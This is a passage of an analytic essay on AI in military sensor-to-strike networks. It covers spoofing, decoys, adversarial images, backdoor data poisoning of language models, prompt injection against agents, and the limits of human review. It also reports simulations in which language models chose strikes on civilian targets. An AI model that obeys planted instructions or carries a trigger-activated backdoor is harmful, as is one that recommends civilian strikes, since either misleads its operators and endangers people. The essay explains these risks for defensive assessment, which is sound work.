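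Richard and colleagues illustrate the limits of sampling with software that moves units between tasks. The software might propose transferring a maintenance unit between support areas, or removing the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester using a standard method would put both proposals in the category "reassign a unit", try one example and assume the other behaves similarly.

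A system can also fail when each of its parts works well. In another scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different troop positions and times. Officers used to notice such conflicts when they talked to each other, but the software has replaced those conversations. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment from outside the military in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models, each of which had complied less than 3 per cent of the time on its own.

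They conclude that public evidence cannot support a broad claim such as "this command system is safe", but that suitable methods could support narrower ones. A force would first define a limited role for the system and the conditions in which it may operate, as makers of driverless cars do for roads and weather. Testers would check the whole sequence of steps, because an acceptable final plan may depend on an unsafe earlier action. Separate software would block certain actions unless they met fixed rules. Repeated runs would show how much the results normally vary, so that testers could recognise a real change.

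Other proposals concern how agents work together and what happens after a system is fielded. Testers would put known errors into the messages between agents and see how far they spread. A force would keep a frozen copy of the approved system and compare its outputs with those of the system in use on some of the same inputs. It would retest the whole group whenever someone added an agent, and buy from several suppliers so that one model's weakness did not appear everywhere. Approval would expire under stated conditions, and a named person or office would be responsible for what remained uncertain.

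Of these methods, injecting errors looks the most useful for the drone at the port, because a test with one false label would have shown the hill battery counting that label twice. Permitted conditions are harder to define in war than on a road, because an enemy tries to create conditions that nobody listed. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods exist only in early research papers and that nobody has validated them in command systems.

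Pentagon policy makes some of these proposals easier and others harder. In May 2026 the department increased the number of companies whose leading AI models may run on its most secret networks from one to eight, which reduces its dependence on any one company. Kane and Chaudhry object that the department did not add evaluators or test facilities to match. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to carry it out. The requirement to adopt new models within 30 days stayed in place. With eight suppliers releasing new versions several times a year, first inspections alone could use up the whole testing budget.

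### Human staffs and graceful degradation

Defenders of automation reply that human staffs are brittle too. Exhausted officers misread maps and get worse at unfamiliar tasks, as the operators in DASH-3 did. In a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, the National Academies expect users to compare an AI system's performance with what they had before it. That comparison is right if it covers bad conditions as well as good ones. Maven's low accuracy in snow would be acceptable if analysts did no better.

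The essay *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that human failures stay local, while a fault in networked machines can appear everywhere at once. It cites Afghan soldiers who turned on American troops. Each attack was deadly but could not spread through the whole army at the speed of a network. This is mostly right, though people who share a map or a doctrine also make the same mistake at the same time. In one Marine Corps story, headquarters had marked an area as impassable, so hardly anybody was watching when an enemy column drove through it.

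Redundancy, meaning spare or overlapping parts, is the usual defence. *Future OE Mission Command and Future OE Decision Cycles* (James, 2019) suggests measuring important things with several sensors and taking a majority vote, which also shows which sensor disagrees with the rest. With three sensors that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in about 0.7 per cent of cases if their errors are independent. If half of each sensor's errors have a cause shared by all three, that figure rises to about 2.7 per cent. A backup of a different kind is therefore more valuable than another copy, so at the port a lookout with a telephone might be more useful than a third radar. Perrow added that every safeguard also makes a system more complex and so creates new ways to fail.

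Graceful degradation means losing capability in steps that operators can see and manage, rather than all at once. In the port example, the best plan for both interceptors leaves an expected loss of 6.0 when the network is working. If the network fails but each crew can still choose its own target, the expected loss rises only to 6.6. If the launchers cannot fire without the network, both missiles get through and the loss is 16.

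However, a battery that may fire alone when its links fail is in the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. It can still stop missiles, but it has lost contact with the people who could tell it that a friendly aircraft was returning. The commander should decide beforehand whether shooting down a friendly aircraft or missing a missile would be worse at that location. If the battery protects a city and no friendly aircraft are flying, it makes sense to let it fire alone. Near a busy air base, the crew should probably need better evidence before firing, even if a missile might get through.

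Operators also have to notice that performance is falling. A lost satellite link is obvious, but a classifier that reports 90 per cent confidence when it is right a quarter of the time gives them no warning. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, favours narrow uses of AI, where people still have a fair idea of what the answer should look like. That expectation would help operators check a recommendation to send one aircraft to one target, but it would help much less with a plan that combines hundreds of aircraft, where the software saves the most time.

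*Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* recommends keeping older stand-alone equipment and training troops to navigate, communicate and command without networks, though it accepts highly automated systems where speed is critical. This advice matters for the smaller staffs that automation makes possible, because if Maven fails, 20 people cannot do by hand what took more than 2,000 in 2003. A force that wants to fall back on human staff work must keep enough officers trained to do it and have them practise with the network switched off, which reduces the saving from automation.

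## Spoofing, jamming and poisoned data

Failure rates from ordinary trials are a poor guide to how a network will perform under attack. Snow and broken transponders affect a network by chance, but an opponent looks for the conditions in which it fails and then creates them, preferably when failure would do the most harm. For example, if a classifier misreads one picture in a thousand, an enemy who learns which one can show it that picture every time.

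Some attacks blind the network, which reduces its capability, but the operators usually know about it. Others cause the network to produce wrong results while it keeps running at full speed. Seven kinds of attack matter for a sensor-to-effector network.

| Attack | What it does | Where it enters the chain | What the attacker needs | Would operators notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns a signal in noise so that nobody can receive it | Detection, navigation and the links between steps | A transmitter that is strong and close enough | Usually at once, though they may suspect a fault |
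| Spoofing | Feeds a system false signals that it accepts as real | Detection and tracking | The signal's format, which is public for civil satellite navigation | Yes if a position jumps, often not if it drifts |
| Physical decoy | Presents a real object that looks like a different one | Detection and identification | Knowledge of what the sensors look for | Often only after the strike, if then |
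| Adversarial example | Alters an input so that a model misreads it | Identification | The model itself, or a similar one to practise on | A person may see an odd pattern, but the software gives no warning |
| Data poisoning | Plants misleading examples in training data | Any step that uses a trained model | A way to get material into that data, long before the battle | Rarely, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger |
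| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in text that a language model reads | Searches, summaries and drafts | A way to get text in front of the model | Only if someone compares the output with the source |
| Intrusion | Gives an outsider access to the network's own software | Any step | A software flaw, a stolen login or an insider | Only with good logs and monitoring |

### Satellite navigation in Ukraine and the Gulf

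A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak. A jammer transmits noise, and one 20 kilometres away is a thousand times closer than the satellites, so at equal transmitting power its signal arrives a million times stronger. A spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals, from which the receiver calculates a precise but wrong position.

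Jamming in Ukraine has made accurate weapons unreliable within months. The Washington Post reported in May 2024, citing Ukrainian military assessments, that fewer than 10 per cent of American GPS-guided Excalibur shells were hitting their targets before Ukraine stopped using them. A program that matches weapons to targets would have kept recommending the shell if it still used the old hit rate. Jamming also cuts the radio links between pilots and their drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, partly because of Russian electronic warfare.

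The war with Iran has spread interference across a shipping region. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites the shipping intelligence firm Windward, which counted more than 1,100 commercial ships with disrupted navigation on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Some displays showed ships at airports, on Iranian land or at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence, another data firm, counted 655 ships and 1,735 separate events between then and 3 March, typically lasting three to four hours each. It found fewer ships over a longer period, so the two firms evidently define interference differently. The disruption they counted was a side effect of militaries trying to throw off drones and missiles.

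A later figure needs more caution. A witness told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). But *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, the British office that relays warnings to merchant ships, records only about 1,450 transits of the strait between 28 February and 6 August, or about nine a day, excluding ships that had turned off their transponders. The witness may have meant the whole Gulf, including ships at anchor, or may have had the wrong year, since Windward gave almost the same number for June 2025. By August, reports of interference had fallen below their March peak, and UKMTO considered projectiles a greater danger. In late September, JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for the region,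 still described interference as recurring.

The source of jamming is also hard to identify. The National names Iran as the main source, while the analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* think the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may also have been jamming signals to protect themselves from satellite-guided weapons. In such a region, a friendly jammer may disrupt a force's navigation, and a commander who assumes an enemy attack could act against the wrong side.

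Crude spoofing is easy to recognise because ships appear to sail in perfect circles or in straight lines across land. Hunt also reports that ships evading sanctions or fishing in protected areas use false signals that imitate a plausible route. A University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys showed in 2013 that a crew might not notice such an attack. With the owner's permission, the team gradually led a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean. No alarm sounded, and the chart showed the yacht on its planned route.

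### Decoys and altered images

Decoys, which are much older than computers, are well suited to deceiving a network that looks for targets automatically. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that, according to Ukrainian officials, Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. The officials had a reason to make the decoys sound successful, but an American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to destroy more of these launchers than the United States had sent. If so, the decoys had deceived Russian forces when they assessed the damage as well as when they searched for targets.

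Russia uses decoys to exhaust air defences. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that more than half the drones flying at Ukraine were unarmed. If half the approaching drones are decoys and the defenders cannot tell them from armed ones, about half the interceptors they fire will go to drones that carry no explosive. A faster network does not reduce this waste unless it also identifies the drones better, and it may empty the launchers sooner.

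An adversarial example exploits the way a model processes its input. In a 2014 laboratory case, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but the model's answer went from "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent. The researchers could set every pixel exactly, which someone painting a vehicle cannot do because distance, dirt and light all change the picture before it reaches the model.

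Field tests have had mixed results. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which made a classifier mistake it for another sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. They had full knowledge of the classifier, which an enemy normally would not have. Jiajun Lu and colleagues had argued in 2017 that altered signs mostly fooled a detector only at certain distances and angles, so a passing car would usually read them correctly at some point. In a test closer to military use, Andrew Du and colleagues (2022) laid printed patterns on and around cars and filmed them from above. The patterns made a detector much less likely to find the cars, although lighting and weather affected the result.

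Simpler tricks that require no knowledge of how a model works inside may be the greater danger for now. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a US test in which eight Marines tried to reach a robot that had learned to recognise people from pictures of Marines walking. Some somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, though any human guard would have seen the box move. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then technology chief of the US command for the Middle East, said that tyres laid on the wings of Russian aircraft made the planes hard for many recognition models to identify.

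Kott and Stump noted in 2019 that computed attacks do not always require inside knowledge, and that a system looking at one image alone has great difficulty detecting them. They expected protection to come from checking the image against other kinds of data. Paint that defeats image recognition, for example, does not change a tank's heat, engine noise or radar echo.

### Poisoned training data and hidden instructions

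Data poisoning happens before a system enters service. The most worrying form creates a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

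Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. If that share were 0.1 per cent, poisoning the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They used 250, or 0.00016 per cent of the tokens. Almost anyone could put 250 documents on the public web, but the attack still depends on a developer collecting them and keeping them after filtering.

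The result covers a narrow kind of backdoor, one that makes a model produce gibberish. A staff officer would notice this at once, and the main harm would be losing the use of the tool. A planning model that ranked one kind of target too low whenever a certain phrase appeared would be far more damaging, but Souly and colleagues tested nothing that complex. They also made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and retrained a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests after one. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that companies do before release. Today's leading models are also probably much larger than the largest model they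 tested, which had 13 billion parameters.

An enemy who has planted a backdoor in a model must also get the trigger to it. If a military staff uses the model to read intercepted communications, the enemy could put the trigger in a radio message. Testers are unlikely to find the trigger first under the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new models, because they don't know what phrase to look for. Military image classifiers learn mostly from restricted pictures, which outsiders cannot edit. But an enemy can still poison this data with decoys, if analysts label a wooden launcher as a real one and developers reuse the picture for training.

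An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the training data. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it processes as one stream of text, and it cannot always tell them apart. In the port example, an agent reads a fishing boat's radio report about two fast, low objects. A false report could include a sentence telling the agent to list the objects as friendly. An officer who read the report would find that sentence absurd, but the agent is used so that officers don't have to read every message.

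The public evidence comes from civilian products. In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, send out internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Later that year Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The designers had tested their defences against fixed attacks, while Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, as a military opponent would.

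Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable than training it to recognise bad instructions. CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), fixes the sequence of actions from the user's request alone before the system reads any outside text, so that text can supply data but cannot add an action. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a set of office tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. It would stop the fishing boat's message from ordering a launch, but not from reporting two objects that do not exist.

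### Intrusion and the Army's 2025 memo

An intruder inside the network can change data after the sensors have recorded it. James gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that made Iranian uranium centrifuges shake themselves apart. The operators' screens showed normal readings, so for a long time they had no reason to step in. A person supervising a weapon through a compromised display can be misled in the same way.

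On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official in the US Army, signed a memo about an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, the network for combat divisions. The memo, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), reads, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system did not log what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might well gain lasting access undetected, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

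The memo found fault with the process as well as the code. Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes its complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Leonel Garciga, Chiulli's superior, replied that the memo was part of the Army's process for sorting and fixing such weaknesses. Anduril, the lead contractor, called it an outdated snapshot. Palantir, a partner in the project, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. This does not contradict the memo, since the flaws that BNN Bloomberg lists are in access rules, logging and outside applications. The memo does not report any break-in.

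The Army has since changed how it checks the software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army now scans each application's code and assesses its risks before adding it to the system, then keeps scanning it during use. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while people investigated. These changes address part of the memo's complaint about visibility. However, the account comes from Army officials, and Axios doesn't report how many flaws remain or give results from a team that tried to break in.

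The Army declared the system "ready to scale" in July 2026 (DVIDS, *Army leaders*), although the general commanding the test division called it "functional but not optimized". The III Armored Corps began receiving it in September (Lawrence 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October the Army hired nine companies to build more applications for a total of $93.6 million (Ceder 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Outside applications were the weak point described in the memo, and the system already contains more than 40 of them. Each new application adds code that an attacker can study and the Army has to keep checking.

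### Checking one source against another

Fusion is one of the best protections against false signals. Many vehicles carry an inertial navigation unit, which measures accelerations and turns and adds them up from a known starting point. It receives no outside signal, so nobody can jam or spoof it by radio. Suppose its position has a standard deviation of 10 metres along one direction, and the satellite fix has one of 5 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of:

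√(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 metres

If a spoofer suddenly moves the satellite position by 60 metres, the difference is about 5.4 standard deviations. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million checks, so the software can safely raise an alarm.

A higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses larger false shifts in position. With one check a second and independent errors, a threshold of three standard deviations, or about 34 metres, gives some 230 false alarms a day. A threshold of five, or 56 metres, gives one in about three weeks, but it lets through a false shift of 40 metres. An error of that size could matter a great deal to a weapon aimed at one building in a street, though it hardly matters to a ship in open water.

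A slow drift in the false position can defeat the check altogether. Inertial errors grow with time, so navigation software regularly corrects the inertial position with the satellite fix. With the errors above, the usual weighting moves the inertial position four-fifths of the way to the fix each time. If the false position drifts by 2 metres a second, the gap at each check never exceeds 2.5 metres, because the correction keeps pulling the inertial position along. After ten minutes the vehicle's estimate is wrong by about 1,200 metres, without having triggered an alarm. A second inertial unit that never receives corrections would expose this drift, but after a few hours its own error may reach kilometres.

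Some deceptions produce no disagreement between sources. Sensors can agree on the position of a wooden decoy launcher because there is a real object there. If someone sets the inertial unit's starting point from a spoofed satellite fix, the unit and the satellite receiver begin with the same error, a form of common-cause failure. When two sources do disagree, the check does not show which one is wrong. Software that always favoured the inertial unit would discard good satellite fixes once that unit had drifted.

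Comparing tracks from different radars can also expose spoofing. The port's two radars, one on the ship and one on the hill, have typical errors of 100 and 50 metres, so their readings of one missile should differ by about 112 metres. If a spoofer shifts the ship's own position by 500 metres, all of the ship's tracks shift by the same amount, putting them about 4.5 standard deviations from the hill radar's. Without that comparison, the software may treat the two readings as separate missiles, and the network would then reserve an interceptor for one that does not exist.

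Sharing tracks between batteries can also spread a false track. Suppose five batteries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting the same false track. If they work alone, the chance that all five accept it is 1 in 100,000. If they share a picture that includes every track any of them reports, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one accepts the false track and it appears on all five screens. Requiring two batteries to report a track before it enters the picture lowers the risk to 8 per cent.

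But requiring a second source also delays warnings of real missiles. If each of the five batteries has an even chance of detecting a real missile in the first few seconds, requiring two detections instead of one raises the network's chance of missing the early warning from about 3 per cent to 19 per cent. A good compromise is to show a track from a single source immediately, marked as unconfirmed, and require the second source only before a launch. The figures also assume that the batteries err independently, but an opponent will try to deceive all five at once.

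### Authentication, varied sensors and work without links

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a signal and whether anyone has altered it. Military satellite signals have long had such protection, and Hunt reports that Europe's Galileo system has offered a civilian version since 2025. Galileo's satellites release the key for checking each message about half a minute after sending it. A merchant ship can wait that long, but a warship with 40 seconds before a missile arrives needs to have been authenticating its position continuously. Authentication does not help against jamming, and someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them late can still mislead a simple receiver.

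James adds that data sent with valid credentials can still be false. A team at West Point changed sensor readings on their way to an application, and the altered data travelled over a trusted link in the correct format. A digital signature made inside the sensor would have caught that change, but it would also certify a false reading if the sensor had been spoofed. Security can also slow people down. According to Axios, an earlier version of the Army's tablet software made soldiers type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, until commanders had the makers replace this with a single login. Soldiers who find a login too slow are likely to leave the tablet unlocked.

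Varied sensors are the best defence against decoys and altered images, because the enemy then has to imitate several kinds of signal at once. A decoy launcher that also gives off heat and the right radio signals costs more to build and is harder to move. Using more sensors also takes the defender time and attention. If turning a camera towards an unknown track and studying the picture takes 60 seconds, it uses a quarter of the four minutes available at the port. That seems worthwhile for a doubtful track, but much less so for one that two radars and a coastguard vessel have already confirmed. The ship with 8 seconds to decide has no time to call on another sensor and can use only those already observing the track.

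A force can also depend less on radio links. Ukraine and Russia now fly many drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which no radio jammer can cut. The spool adds weight, and the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. For navigation, crews can fall back on radar, charts and the stars, and Britain's coastguard agency has told shipping companies to prepare to do so. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that such skills help people notice an attack as well as survive it, because an operator who can do the job by hand is more likely to see when a machine's output goes wrong.

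Armies would find the change harder than merchant ships. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the November hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space, The National reports. He said soldiers with maps and compasses could not fight efficiently without them. James writes that by the end of the Second World War, a practised division staff could produce and carry out a one-page order in less than 24 hours, and that later exercises cut this to under eight. A division that has to switch off a compromised network may therefore need much longer for each order, especially if its staff is out of practice. During the Army's desert test in 2026, some soldiers lost access to parts of the new system. Others had kept maps on whiteboards, mainly because they were still learning to use their tablets.

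Machines that lose their communications links also need the defensive software that Kott and Stump propose, which would find and delete malware without human approval. They accept that the software may delete something the machine needs. That risk is reasonable for a sensor that would otherwise send data to the enemy, but harder to accept for the computer that controls a crewed vehicle's brakes.

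Any of these defences may raise an alarm whose cause the operator cannot determine. *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations*, written for helicopter pilots by the European aviation safety agency (EASA), advises them to treat every integrity warning as real, slow down if necessary and switch to backups or visual navigation. A helicopter pilot can usually do this safely. But if an air-defence crew stops trusting its tracks whenever an alarm sounds, an enemy can stop it from firing just by triggering the alarm.

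## Human judgement: when approval is oversight and when it is not

Most defences against deception ultimately rely on a person to decide what an alarm means. An officer also usually approves the launch of a strike, and armed forces point to that officer when asked who controls the network. A signature or a button press shows only that the officer agreed. For approval to count as oversight, the officer must be able to find out that a recommendation is wrong and stop it from being carried out. The records of a strike may look the same whether or not the officer could do this.

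### Five conditions

Meaningful human control means control by a person who has the information, time and power to decide otherwise. An auditor can test for it by checking five conditions.

| Condition | What an auditor can check | How it fails while someone still approves |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether the screen shows the evidence, its date and anything that contradicts it | The officer sees a label and a confidence score, but not the old photograph behind them |
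| Time | Minutes per case in the system's log | Cases arrive faster than anyone can read them |
| Skill | The share of deliberately planted errors that the officer catches | The officer has never done the task by hand and can't tell a poor result from a good one |
| Authority | What happened to officers who refused | A refusal needs a written explanation to a superior, while approval needs one click |
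| A real alternative | Whether the officer could wait, look again or choose another target or weapon | The plan has no spare time and no second option |

All five conditions have to hold at once. At the port, the officer has up to four minutes, enough to study one track. But in the case of the friendly drone, the screen did not show that the second source had only repeated the first, so ten more minutes with that screen would not have helped. On the warship with 8 seconds to decide, even a perfect display would not help, because nobody could read it in time.

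An officer can lack effective authority to refuse a strike even when no rule forbids refusing. An officer who approves a bad strike shares the blame with the analysts, the software and the general who set the pace, but may have to answer alone for refusing a good one. Many people in that position will approve doubtful strikes.

### The time budget

Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations an hour and 20 officers share them. Each officer gets 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one officer can do six an hour, and checking them all would take about 167 officers. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real headquarters.

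Both numbers come from Probasco's study of the XVIII Airborne Corps, where the 1,000 is a goal, not a measured rate. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes the goal as an existing capability, saying Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

In 2024, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported a lower estimate from a targeting officer in the corps. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept," and said he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which is 45 seconds each instead of two minutes.

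The rate was much lower in the war with Iran. The first day averaged about 42 targets an hour, so 20 officers on duty around the clock, dividing the targets among them, would have had nearly 29 minutes for each one. Staffs had also prepared many of the targets in advance. The first day's total therefore doesn't prove that anybody rushed. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many people checked the targets, and when.

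A headquarters can also divide its review time unevenly. If officers spend ten minutes on each of the 50 most doubtful recommendations and 30 seconds on each of the other 950, reviewing all 1,000 takes about 16 officer-hours, which 20 officers can manage in an hour. This is a good argument for automation if the software sorts the cases correctly. But a target that has been on an approved list for years looks routine, so one with an out-of-date record would probably get only 30 seconds.

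### Experiments on automation bias

People often accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when they have the time. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead them to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested how students used an automated aid in a simple flight simulator. When the usually reliable aid failed to report certain events, students who had it responded correctly to 59 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for students who had the same instruments but no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the researchers had told them that the other instruments were always right.

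In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a suggestion attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

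This suggests that giving soldiers a short introduction to AI could do harm by replacing distrust with too much trust. That remains a guess, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Their participants were also members of the public whose mistakes had no consequences.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from drone strikes, to make the stakes feel real. Participants then saw a rapid series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

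Professionals make these errors too. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other indicators showed no fire. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors 20 hours of training in AI, then asked them to diagnose written cases with a language model's help. Doctors who received advice with planted errors in half of the cases scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for doctors who received advice without planted errors.

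Studies of serving officers have mostly measured attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. This finding is mildly reassuring, but the survey can't show whether these officers would catch a wrong recommendation at the end of a long shift.

Better software makes checking harder in one respect, because its errors are rarer and people tend to miss what they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

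If officers reviewing targets behave the same way, they will miss 16 errors when the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and 3 when it is wrong in 10. The more accurate software is clearly preferable, but the officers catch only 7 of its 10 errors, compared with 84 of 100 for the less accurate software. A force that counts on them as a strong second check will overestimate them.

Language models may give reviewers unlawful options to catch. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for the warring states. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models' average score for tolerance of civilian deaths, on Drinkall's scale, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These are older models without military adaptation, and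 Drinkall does not claim to predict how adapted ones would behave. If the pattern carried over, reviewers would receive the worst recommendations when they had been on duty longest.

### One person and a swarm

OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested how many robots one person can supervise. It ended with an exercise in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One team's commander supervised up to 110 drones, 30 ground robots and 50 simulated vehicles. The commander chose prepared tactics, such as surrounding a building, and software assigned the vehicles and planned their routes.

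Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker (2023) estimated the commander's workload from wearable sensors. The workload often crossed the overload threshold, usually for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions. They concluded that one person can deploy 100 robots of different kinds on realistic missions.

This is good evidence that one person can direct a swarm, though it comes from one team, whose technicians and safety pilots looked after the vehicles. It offers little evidence that one person can judge what each robot does. Someone dividing their attention equally among 140 vehicles would have about 26 seconds per hour for each. The robots also recognised their targets by reading printed codes, so nobody had to tell a fighter from a civilian.

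Control over each machine may be the wrong aim for a network of AI and robots. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them. They propose that the commander state the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, then monitor progress, as in mission command with human subordinates.

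That describes the OFFSET commander's job fairly well. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the aim and use their initiative sensibly, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. They illustrate the idea with an imagined operation, not a trial. Their proposal also means that people need information and skill earlier, because whoever sets the limits has to know how the swarm will interpret them.

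### Loss of skill and the moral buffer

An officer learns to doubt an output mostly by having done the work without the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle the cases it can't, while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

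Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots and found that they could still handle the controls fairly well after years of automated flying, but had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A targeting officer's work depends almost entirely on mental skills like these. Before Maven, staff spent most of their time gathering data, which was slow but presumably taught them to recognise out-of-date records.

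Cummings, the former Navy aviator, has described another effect of automation: a "moral buffer", or sense of distance from an act that lets people shift responsibility for it onto the machine. Physical distance alone doesn't seem to produce it. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) found that US drone pilots received mental-health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences between the groups. But drone crews may watch a person for days before a strike, while an officer approving a list may see only a name and a score.

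### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them that the system scored people by their resemblance to known militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects in the first weeks of the war. The army allowed officers to rely on its lists after a check of several hundred names found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and that he spent 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

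If this account is correct, the check would have been weak even with more time. Confirming the target's sex catches an error only when the software has picked a woman, and it can't distinguish a militant from a male relative or neighbour with similar contacts. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been wrongly marked. One officer could check every name in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

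The army denied the central claims, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that the system exists and that analysts consult it, but they disagree about whether its output amounted to a decision and how long people spent checking it. Logs of review times and refusals would settle much of this, but the army has not published them.

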